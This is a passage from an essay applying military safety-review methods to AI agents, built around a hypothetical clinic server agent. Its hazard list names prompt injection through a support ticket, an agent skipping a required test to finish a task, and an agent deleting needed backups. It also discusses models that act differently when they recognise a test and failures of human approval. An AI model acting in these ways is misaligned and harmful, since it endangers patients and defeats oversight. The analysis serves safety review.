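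A stronger approach is to build the bounds into the product. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a software layer that blocks any part of a plan outside the domain. For example, a hospital robot might be able to cross a crowded corridor, but the layer would prevent it from doing so during hours when the hospital bans robots. If the robot still left its domain, none of the safety guarantees would apply.

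Restrictions work best on actions that ordinary software can recognize. A program can easily reject a command to delete a server that isn't on an approved list. A ban on medical advice in a chatbot is much harder to enforce, because a question about an overdose in a novel may contain the same words as a question from someone who has just overdosed. If the developer has released the model's weights, users can remove the restriction.

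A developer can also use a narrow domain to keep foreseeable uses out of the review. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) suggests that evaluators declare in advance which responses they will examine and which they will leave out. That makes an evaluation clearer, but people can still ask the model about the omitted subjects. If a developer excludes medical advice from the review while millions of people ask the model about their symptoms, the board should treat medical advice as a use. Reviewers should define the domain by how people can be expected to use the model, regardless of the terms of service.

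### A file in two parts

One possible answer is to divide the safety file. The developer would write one part about what the model can do in any setting, and each product or setting would have its own part.

| | The model anywhere | One product or setting |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One version of the weights, with and without the usual safeguards | The tools, permissions, users, monitoring and surroundings |
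| Typical question | Can the model break into well-protected computers? | Can the agent delete a clinic's records without approval? |
| Who writes it | The developer | The product's supplier, with facts from the customer |
| What it cannot settle | Whether a particular product is safe | Whether the model is dangerous elsewhere |

The parts have to refer to each other. If tests show that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents, the product's engineers should assume it will do so in their product. They would then have to show that something other than the model limits the harm, as weapons engineers do when they set the software's failure probability to 1.

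The board has good reasons to review the model by itself. A developer can use a model internally or release its weights before any customer has a product to review. Some abilities, such as breaking into computers, are dangerous in so many settings that it makes more sense to test for them once than to ask thousands of customers to repeat the work. Most of those customers would also lack the skill and access to do it.

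The argument against reviewing only the model is that its results may reveal little about a product. Dobbe discusses software that predicts crime. Engineers might adjust the model to meet a mathematical test of fairness, but officers who already over-police certain neighborhoods could still use its output to make more arrests there. Those arrests would then become training data for the next version, and nobody could find this problem by examining the model alone.

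The gap is wider for agents because some of their actions can't be undone. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nothing can filter an email an agent has already sent. Small errors can also build up over many steps. In tests for *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), some agents first voiced caution or refused, then took the unsafe action after repeated steps. The paper attributes this to the loop the agent runs in, not to the model's language. But at least one model kept its actions consistent with its stated intentions, so the choice of model seems to matter too.

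A board should therefore require evidence about both the model and the system around it for an ordinary product. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that developers pair tests of a model with a hazard analysis of the system around it. A public release of weights is an exception because nobody controls the settings in which people will run them. The evidence about the model then has to justify the release by itself.

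The main danger of dividing the file is that each author may rely on the other to address a hazard. A developer could say that customers are responsible for safe use, while a customer assumes the developer has already dealt with the risk. Every hazard should have one named owner, even when its causes appear in both parts of the file.

### Harm that somebody intends

The military standard's limit to *unintentional* harm makes sense for a weapon, because commanders and lawyers decide separately whom to attack, and guards keep the weapon away from thieves. But an AI developer sells access to strangers, some of whom may cause harm on purpose. Under the standard, it would be a mishap if an agent exposed patients' records by mistakenly leaving a database open, but a literal reader could leave a criminal's use of the agent to steal the same records out of the hazard list.

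The 2023 change to the standard doesn't close this gap, because the definition of civilian harm that DeLuca and Vega reproduce concerns military operations during hostilities, not crime.

Military analysts sometimes include deliberate attacks among the hazards they list. Johnson describes a study of decision aids for air and missile defense that listed four types of failure: faulty operation, programming errors, problems between people and machines, and attack by an adversary. Khlaaf also treats security threats as hazards and would include security analysis in the wider safety assessment.

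Safety analysis and security analysis still need different skills. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that an attack can start a physical accident, but that covering either subject does not cover the other. Unlike an electrical surge in a launcher, an attacker looks for the weakest part of the system and will keep changing a message until the agent obeys it. A board for AI models therefore needs members who know security, and it should see the security team's findings in the same file.

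Harm that a model causes while pursuing a goal is harder to classify. Suppose a customer tells an agent to reduce storage costs and it deletes the only backups. No person intended the loss, so it should count as a mishap. But the agent did not delete the backups by accident in the ordinary sense, and an engineer might find no malfunction. The board needs to include such cases in its list of hazards, but it does not need to decide whether the agent had an intention.

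A simple fix is to define a mishap in AI review as harm that the model contributes to, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition should exclude losses that the affected people have agreed to, such as the loss of old files that a customer chose to delete. Each entry in the hazard list could also record whether the harm would come from an accident, misuse or the model's pursuit of a goal, since the remedies will often differ.

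### Finding hazards when no part has failed

Some of the most important hazards arise when every part works as designed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. All three tools have worked and the conflict is resolved, but the agent has revealed the user's illness.

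System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it on the principle that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Dobbe applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that the analysis should include the people and institutions around a model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method in four steps.

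1. Analysts list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to each controller. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
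4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

A common cause in the last step is that the controller's model of what it controls is wrong. The calendar agent had no information that the appointment was private. Doshi and colleagues turn such findings into rules that separate software can enforce, such as never letting private details reach the email tool without the user's consent. They checked the rules in a formal model and found that they made the leak impossible with the given tools but still let the agent reschedule meetings. However, they chose an agent with one job because they consider it difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

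The standard's ten analysis tasks do not include STPA by name, but a contract could add it. STPA can take a modest amount of staff time. In a Google pilot cited by Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service and found defects that, if discovered early, would probably have been fixed in time to prevent at least four major incidents. When Mylius reviewed AI developers' frameworks, the developers had described workshops and expert discussions but no structured method for finding hazards.

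Carlucci and colleagues later applied STPA to a coding agent that a typical AI developer might use internally. One of the unsafe commands they found was a stop order that reached the agent too late. The safety team might see the danger but have to wait for permission to act, or the warning might sit in a queue. Both delays can happen without any part failing, and a test of the model alone would miss them.

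One analysis combined STPA with two related methods. Its review of developers' published policies found a named controller with authority to widen an agent's deployment but none with authority to narrow it. Its study of how ordinary work varies found that a code reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may confirm it instead of checking the code independently. The analysis relied on public documents and did not test whether these problems occur at any real company. Other analysts might draw the system differently and find other hazards.

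STPA can also be applied to the tools that analysts use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that helps write hazard analyses. One of the hazards it lists is the tool emailing a report that still has unresolved errors. A developer that uses AI to prepare its safety file should include that tool in the analysis.

### An agent that runs a company's servers

Suppose a company runs appointment and records software for 40 clinics on rented cloud servers. It buys an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model, to administer the servers. The agent reads server logs and support tickets and searches the web for technical advice. It can restart servers, install updates, change network settings, manage access keys and delete unused storage.

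Six human administrators give the agent instructions. One of them must approve any restart, update or deletion, and the agent does everything else by itself. Monitoring software sends alerts to the administrator on duty, who can stop the agent. The stated domain covers only the appointment and records servers.

The third step of STPA identifies how an ordinary command can be dangerous. Suppose the agent must open a temporary connection so an outside engineer can repair a fault in the records database. If it does not open the connection, the clinics stay without records. But it could give thieves a way in if it opens a connection nobody needs, opens one before turning on the password check, or leaves one open after the repair.

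Other studies suggest more entries. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that use one approval twice or obey an instruction hidden in a bug report. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) explains that attackers don't have to break into a tool if they can persuade an authorized agent to misuse it. A first hazard list for the company's agent might contain these eight entries.

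| Hazard | Possible cause | Mishap | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can delete storage that is still in use | Nobody labeled an archive, and the agent classifies it as old test data | Clinics permanently lose medical records | Patients and clinic staff |
| 2. The agent can leave the database open to the internet | Its session ends before it closes a repair connection | Thieves copy the records | Patients |
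| 3. The agent can use one approval twice | The approval system does not cancel an approval after use | A second restart stops bookings, and patients miss urgent appointments | Patients and clinic staff |
| 4. An order to stop can arrive too late | An alert waits in a queue while a bad setting spreads | Clinics lose access to records, and a doctor prescribes a drug without seeing an allergy | Patients and doctors |
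| 5. The agent can obey instructions hidden in text | An outsider puts a command in a support ticket | The agent sends out an access key, and the outsider steals records | Patients and the company |
| 6. An insider can use the agent for sabotage | A dismissed administrator's account still works | The agent shuts down the servers at that person's request | Patients, clinics and the company |
| 7. The agent can bypass a safeguard to finish a task | After several failed repairs, it skips a test it had earlier insisted on | A faulty update mixes up patients' prescriptions | Patients and doctors |
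| 8. The customer can connect equipment that nobody reviewed | A clinic adds its vaccine refrigerator alarms, and the agent shuts down their server as idle | Patients receive spoiled vaccine | Patients, including children |

An analyst who took "unintentional" literally could leave the hidden instructions and the sabotage off this list. An analyst looking for broken parts could miss the late order to stop, because the alert, the queue and the stop button would all have worked as designed. Looking only inside the stated domain, an analyst would also miss the refrigerator alarms, which lie outside it.

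Patients appear in every row, although they neither bought the agent nor agreed to its use. Dobbe argues that vulnerable people should have a say in a system's design and in the controls on it. For this agent, the analysts should at least interview clinic staff before finishing the list, since a nurse is more likely than a server administrator to know what else the clinic has plugged in.

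## Estimating how severe and how likely a model's harms are

Each of the eight hazards on the server agent's list needs a severity category and a probability level. The military scales work well for some of them. If the agent deleted an archive and restoring it cost $2 million, the severity would be Critical. If clinics lost access to their records and a patient died of a drug reaction because the doctor could not see the allergy on file, the severity would be Catastrophic.

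The military severity table fits the theft of records badly because it has no column for loss of privacy. If thieves published the records of 100,000 patients and the company's costs came to $800,000, the theft would be rated Marginal, the same category as a sprained back that keeps one employee at home for a day. A board can add a privacy description to each category, such as the exposure of more than 10,000 health records for Critical. The Department of Defense allows formally approved changes to its scales, and in 2012 it raised the dollar values in the severity table.

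### Severity above one death

The spoiled vaccine case shows a different problem, which is that the Catastrophic category has no upper limit. The simplest fix is to divide the category into tiers, each ten times worse than the last. The tiers below start at the military table's thresholds of one death or $10 million.

| Tier | Deaths in one mishap | Financial loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 to 9 | $10 million to under $100 million | A patient dies after clinics lose access to their records |
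| C2 | 10 to 99 | $100 million to under $1 billion | Spoiled vaccine leaves children unprotected in a measles outbreak |
| C3 | 100 to 999 | $1 billion to under $10 billion | A faulty update by many copies of an agent shuts down hospitals across a country |
| C4 | 1,000 to 9,999 | $10 billion to under $100 billion | An attacker uses a model to cut off a region's power in winter |
| C5 | 10,000 or more | $100 billion or more | A terrorist uses a model to make a weapon that starts an epidemic |

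Most published definitions of severe AI harm set a single threshold instead of a scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models) sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A developer that used only OpenAI's threshold would have no category for a mishap that killed 300 people.

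A tier can also describe an event instead of a death toll. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of someone acquiring a biological weapon. Engineers can apply such a tier without guessing how many people would die, but a weapon that could kill ten people then falls in the same tier as one that could kill a million.

New severity tiers are of little use unless the probability scale also changes. In the military matrix, a Catastrophic hazard with a probability below 1 in a million is Medium, and the program manager may accept it. For a mishap that would kill 1,000 people, the matching limit would be 1 in a billion, if 1,000 deaths count as 1,000 times as bad as one. Many people would want a stricter limit, because a town that loses 1,000 residents in a day also loses its nurses and teachers. Engineers can't determine by testing how strict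 the limits should be, so a developer's directors or, better, a public body should set them before anyone rates a model.

### What a failure rate counts

Probability is harder to assess than severity. Suppose the server company gives its agent 50 tasks a day, or 18,250 a year, and the developer's customers together give such agents two million tasks a day. The table shows three invented failure rates in different units of exposure.

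| Failures per task | One task | One customer for a year | All customers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Remote | Frequent: about 2 failures | Frequent: about 73,000 failures, or 200 a day |
| 1 in a million | Remote | Probable: a 1 in 55 chance of a failure | Frequent: about 730 failures, or 2 a day |
| 1 in a billion | Improbable | Remote: a 1 in 55,000 chance | Frequent: about a 50% chance |

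If each failure could kill a patient, the risk in the last row would be Medium per task, Serious per customer and High across all use. Only the unit has changed, as in the launcher example, but here each risk level would need a different official's signature.

A board should therefore ask for all three ratings. A clinic deciding whether to buy the agent needs the rate per customer. The developer needs the rate across all use, because releasing the model exposes everyone at once. The rate per task is useful to engineers, but it is the easiest of the three to present as harmless.

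Regulators in other industries also set their limits per unit of operation. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, an airline flying 10 million hours a year could expect a given failure of this kind about once a century. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The number of nuclear plants changes slowly, but the number of tasks people give a model could double in a few months. The rating across all use would then be out of date even if the model had not changed.

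Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred launchers corrode at different speeds, so they are unlikely to fail at the same time. But if a popular technical website posts bad advice that the agent tends to follow, thousands of copies could make the same change within an hour. An average of two failures a day might mean two every day, or none for a year and then 730 at once. So many simultaneous failures could overwhelm the people who repair the damage, so analysts should rate them as a separate hazard in a higher severity tier.

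Exposure also depends on which safeguards are running. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, which works out to roughly 400,000 unfiltered contractor chats a day. Contractors are probably much less likely than anonymous strangers to want a weapon, so the number of chats overstates the danger. Still, a rating that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong for those eleven months. A reviewer should ask what share of a model's traffic each safeguard covers and how the developer knows.

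### What a clean test record can prove

The failure rates above were invented. To estimate a real one, the developer could run the agent through many test tasks and count its failures. A very safe agent might not fail any of them, but the developer can still calculate what that result implies about its failure rate.

Call the true failure rate *p*. The chance that the agent passes one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

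(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a device has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why 300 trials of the launcher's interrupter without a failure supported a failure rate below 1 in 100.

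Suppose the server agent passes 30,000 trials without deleting anything it shouldn't. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which allows up to 200 failures a day at two million tasks a day. The developer would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in a million, or two failures a day. If the agent failed once in 30,000 trials, the bound would rise to about 4.74/30,000, or about 316 failures a day. The trials can't show whether the true rate is far below the bound, or even zero.

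Computing costs do not rule out three million trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) A trial with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost 60 cents, so three million would cost $1.8 million. Checking the results is harder, because a person who spent five minutes on each trial would need about 125 working years. The developer would therefore have to automate most of the checking.

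The calculation also rests on several assumptions, and each can fail for an AI model.

The trials must be independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and make 100 slightly different versions of each, but the agent handles all versions of a scenario alike, they learn little more from the 30,000 trials than they would from 300, and the bound is close to 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use. Tests on thirty thousand tidy servers don't show how a model would behave at a clinic where someone stored the only copy of an archive in a folder called "temp". The testers must also notice every failure. If an automatic checker misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

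The failure rate can't be assumed to stay fixed when someone is attacking the agent. If a hidden instruction worked once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tried 10,000 wordings would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a clever attacker would need fewer attempts. Trials in which the agent handles ordinary support tickets without failure are therefore almost no evidence that it resists hidden instructions.

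AI safety researchers worry most about the assumption that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike an interrupter, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. If it behaved well only when it recognized a test, three million clean trials would be no better evidence of safety than 30. The developer therefore needs other kinds of evidence, or protections that work even if the model misbehaves.

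### Whether a risk matrix is good enough

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. Two invented hazards show how this happens in the military version.

| | Loss | Probability | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | $10 million | 1 in 500,000 | $20 | 1D, Serious |
| Hazard B | $9 million | 1 in 2,000 | $4,500 | 2D, Medium |

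Hazard B's average loss is 225 times Hazard A's, but B gets the lower risk rating because its loss is classed as Critical and A's as Catastrophic. Their probabilities fall in the same category, even though B's is 250 times A's.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. When severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Harms from AI models probably follow this pattern, since models make small mistakes every day and none is yet known to have caused an epidemic.

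Some of these faults can be fixed. A board could split the military's Remote level, which covers a thousandfold range of probability, into three levels. In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), Nijs Jan Duijm proposed replacing the boxes in some cases with a diagram with continuous scales, where hazards A and B would be plotted by their estimated probability and severity.

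A more basic reply is that military programs use the matrix mainly to decide who has to sign off on a risk. It would be a poor way to divide a safety budget between two hazards, but it can still send most of the serious dangers to a senior official. It also makes engineers write down their judgments where a reviewer can challenge them. If a program abandoned the matrix, somebody would still have to decide which risks deserved an executive's attention, perhaps with no record of the reasons. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them.

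For AI models, the matrix seems worth keeping for this limited purpose. The developer should record the estimated range beside each rating and, when it has numbers, use them to choose between remedies.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

Often nobody has a usable estimate of how likely the worst harms are. To estimate the chance that a model contributes to a biological attack, a developer would have to know how many groups want to attempt one, how many have a laboratory, how often they would fail without AI, and how much the model would help. The developer can directly test only how much the model would help.

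Developers base most of their limits on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues call these capability thresholds and contrast them with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model can raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. Stating the limit first makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has is acceptable. But a numerical limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and estimates for AI are so uncertain that a low one would be hard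 to disprove.

A capability threshold serves roughly the same purpose as the military's software criticality index. Both are used to set how much protection a system needs when nobody can estimate its failure rate. Their shared weakness is that neither measures the risk that remains once the protection is in place.

### The biology judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defined in the system card for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

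- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a *novel* weapon of this kind.

Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

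The published evidence is mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from an exercise in which participants worked with the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths.

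However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. The feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision, because a model that saves experts time on plans that would probably fail has not replaced those experts.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks which higher score would have changed it. Neither threshold contains a number. Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgment, which Mowshowitz describes as going by "vibes". He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

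The earlier models approached CB-2 gradually. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Experts rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist), while a third gave it a 0. When experts disagree that much, a one-point change between models may mean very little.

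Another test of Mythos 5.1 fits less well with the idea that specialists remain essential. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the general microbiologists', and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. Five teams are too few to settle whether specialists are essential, and a doctorate does not make a biologist one of the few world-leading specialists that CB-2 describes.

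Anthropic adds protections before a model crosses the CB-2 threshold. It restricted access to some biology abilities in Mythos 5 and 5.1 although it had judged both to be below the threshold. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. It is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply to use Mythos.

This makes the threshold less decisive than it sounds, which is sensible when the evidence is ambiguous. But it leaves outsiders unsure what would trigger each extra protection. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has removed. A developer could announce, for example, that it will restrict access if any plan scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility and stop the release if any scores 7. The numbers would be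 somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would have chosen them before seeing the results.

### Attempts to estimate the risk in numbers

Developers usually describe likelihood in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have undiscovered severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behavior in most situations. It supports this with four lines of evidence that individually make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If a model could hide its aims, both Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones would be less reliable. One large surge could likewise defeat both the launcher's shielding and its interrupter.

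Changes in verbal ratings are also hard to interpret. The same report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Other companies also have much to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 14 percent for risk modeling. The company planned to score the likelihood, severity and observability of each harm but had not set out the steps that would lead to it.

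*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes dividing the risk into separate scenarios. For each one, analysts estimate how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to the end, and how much harm would follow. Multiplying the three gives the scenario's expected harm per year. Analysts also estimate the harm without AI to see how much the model adds.

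The server agent's fifth hazard, hidden instructions in a support ticket, can serve as an example with invented figures.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2% | 1% |
| Loss from each success | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected loss per year | $120,000 | $600,000 |

The agent adds $480,000 a year to the expected loss, mainly because it is easier to trick than a human administrator. If a separate key store that the agent can't open would prevent most of this added loss and cost $50,000 a year, the company should buy it. But if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total expected loss of $600,000 could be anywhere from about $22,000 to $16 million. The company should keep this range in the file, because the single figure looks far more certain than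 it is.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and calls its results tentative. Some of its estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. Critics say a Delphi study takes too long to repeat for every model, so the paper also tried using language models to simulate the experts. That would be much faster, but ten experts simulated by the same model would not give independent opinions, and a developer would be relying on AI to estimate how dangerous AI is.

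The method is weakest for harms that have never happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that analysts may have to rely on expert opinion for rare, severe harms, and that researchers have hardly studied how well this works for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the problem that nobody can list every possible catastrophe, and proposes alternating between inventing plausible catastrophes and estimating the probability and loss of each. Different people should probably do these two jobs, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, especially to its author.

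For more ordinary harms, a numerical forecast has an advantage over a developer's label such as "low" because the forecast can be checked against what happens. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold. If recorded damage then barely changes from one year to the next, analysts know they have to revise the forecast.

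## Matching the evidence required to the model's freedom to act

Most of the server agent's hazards have a severity category but no trustworthy failure rate. A board can instead rate how much control the model has, as weapons engineers do for ordinary software. To do so, it must rewrite the control categories and find evidence to replace the analyses that nobody can perform on a neural network.

### Control categories for AI models

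The table below adapts the military's five control categories. It is an illustration, not an official scale.

| Category | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It acts, and nothing can stop or undo a mistake before someone suffers harm | An agent permanently deletes storage that has no backup |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | It acts, but an independent safeguard has time to stop or undo a mistake | An agent deletes storage, but a separate system keeps a copy for 30 days |
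| 3 Redundant | It proposes an action that someone else must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | An administrator checks each deletion, and a separate system keeps copies |
| 4 Influential | It gives information that a person has the time and means to check | A model lists storage that looks unused in a monthly report |
| 5 No safety impact | Its output cannot contribute to a mishap | A model writes invitations to the office party |

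A model that only provides information can still belong in a high category, as a warning display can. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient at home that chest pain can wait until morning. The patient has little time and perhaps no other way to check the advice, so the chatbot belongs in category 1 or 2.

Deliberate harm requires an extra rule that people count as safeguards only if they are trying to prevent the harm. If someone asks a model how to make a weapon, that person must act on the answer before an attack can happen, which would otherwise suggest category 4. But because the person wants the attack to succeed, the model belongs in category 1 unless something outside the user's control, such as a filter on the model's answers, can intervene.

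*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the many published scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator at level 1, collaborator at 2, consultant at 3, approver at 4 and observer at 5. The military's scale is numbered in the opposite direction, with level 1 giving the software the most control.

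The names can also be misleading because different scales use the same name differently. One scale compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "consultant" for an AI that helps only when a person asks, while Feng and colleagues use it for the person, with the agent doing most of the planning.

A more important difference is that Feng's levels describe how much the user takes part, while the military's categories depend on whether anything can prevent the harm. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that does calculations all day without supervision, which is highly autonomous but can do little damage if its only tool is a calculator. An agent at level 4 might ask before spending money but not before deleting files, which could put its deletions in category 1. At level 5 the user has only an emergency off switch, which would justify category 2 only if somebody could use it in time.

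### One model in several categories

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from a model's ability. A developer can make a very capable model get approval before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised. The same weights can therefore fall into several categories, even within one product.

| The server agent's function | Current safeguard | Category |
|---|---|---|
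| Suggesting long-term repairs | Administrators can check the suggestions before acting | 4 |
| Deleting storage | An administrator must approve | 2 if the approval works, otherwise 1 |
| Changing network settings | The administrator on duty can stop the agent after an alert | 2 if the order arrives in time, otherwise 1 |
| Managing access keys | None that works before a thief could copy a key | 1 |

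The categories change when a customer connects new equipment, as the clinic did with its vaccine refrigerator alarms. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. The developer usually cannot see these changes, so the product's supplier has to do the rating, with the customer's help.

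### When human approval counts

An approval step is a safeguard only if the approver has the time, information and skill to refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

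An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. A company that added human approval to the automatic check would have gained very little, and it would be wrong to count them as two strong, independent protections.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no real files to lose, and an administrator guarding a company's records might take more care. But ordinary users of the product approve 97 percent of permission requests. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users choose between the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they do.

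Time is part of the problem. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review under pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

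In 31 cases, the request did not tell the user enough. For example, it might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show only a bare command on a single line. A better screen might say, "This will delete the only copy of 12,000 patient records." *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested, with 80 reviewers, a design that linked each request to the agent's earlier actions and showed their combined consequences. Seeing these together matters because several steps that look harmless can add up to something the user never allowed.

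Even attentive people may lack the skill to catch an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would while remembering the agent's plan and everything it has done.

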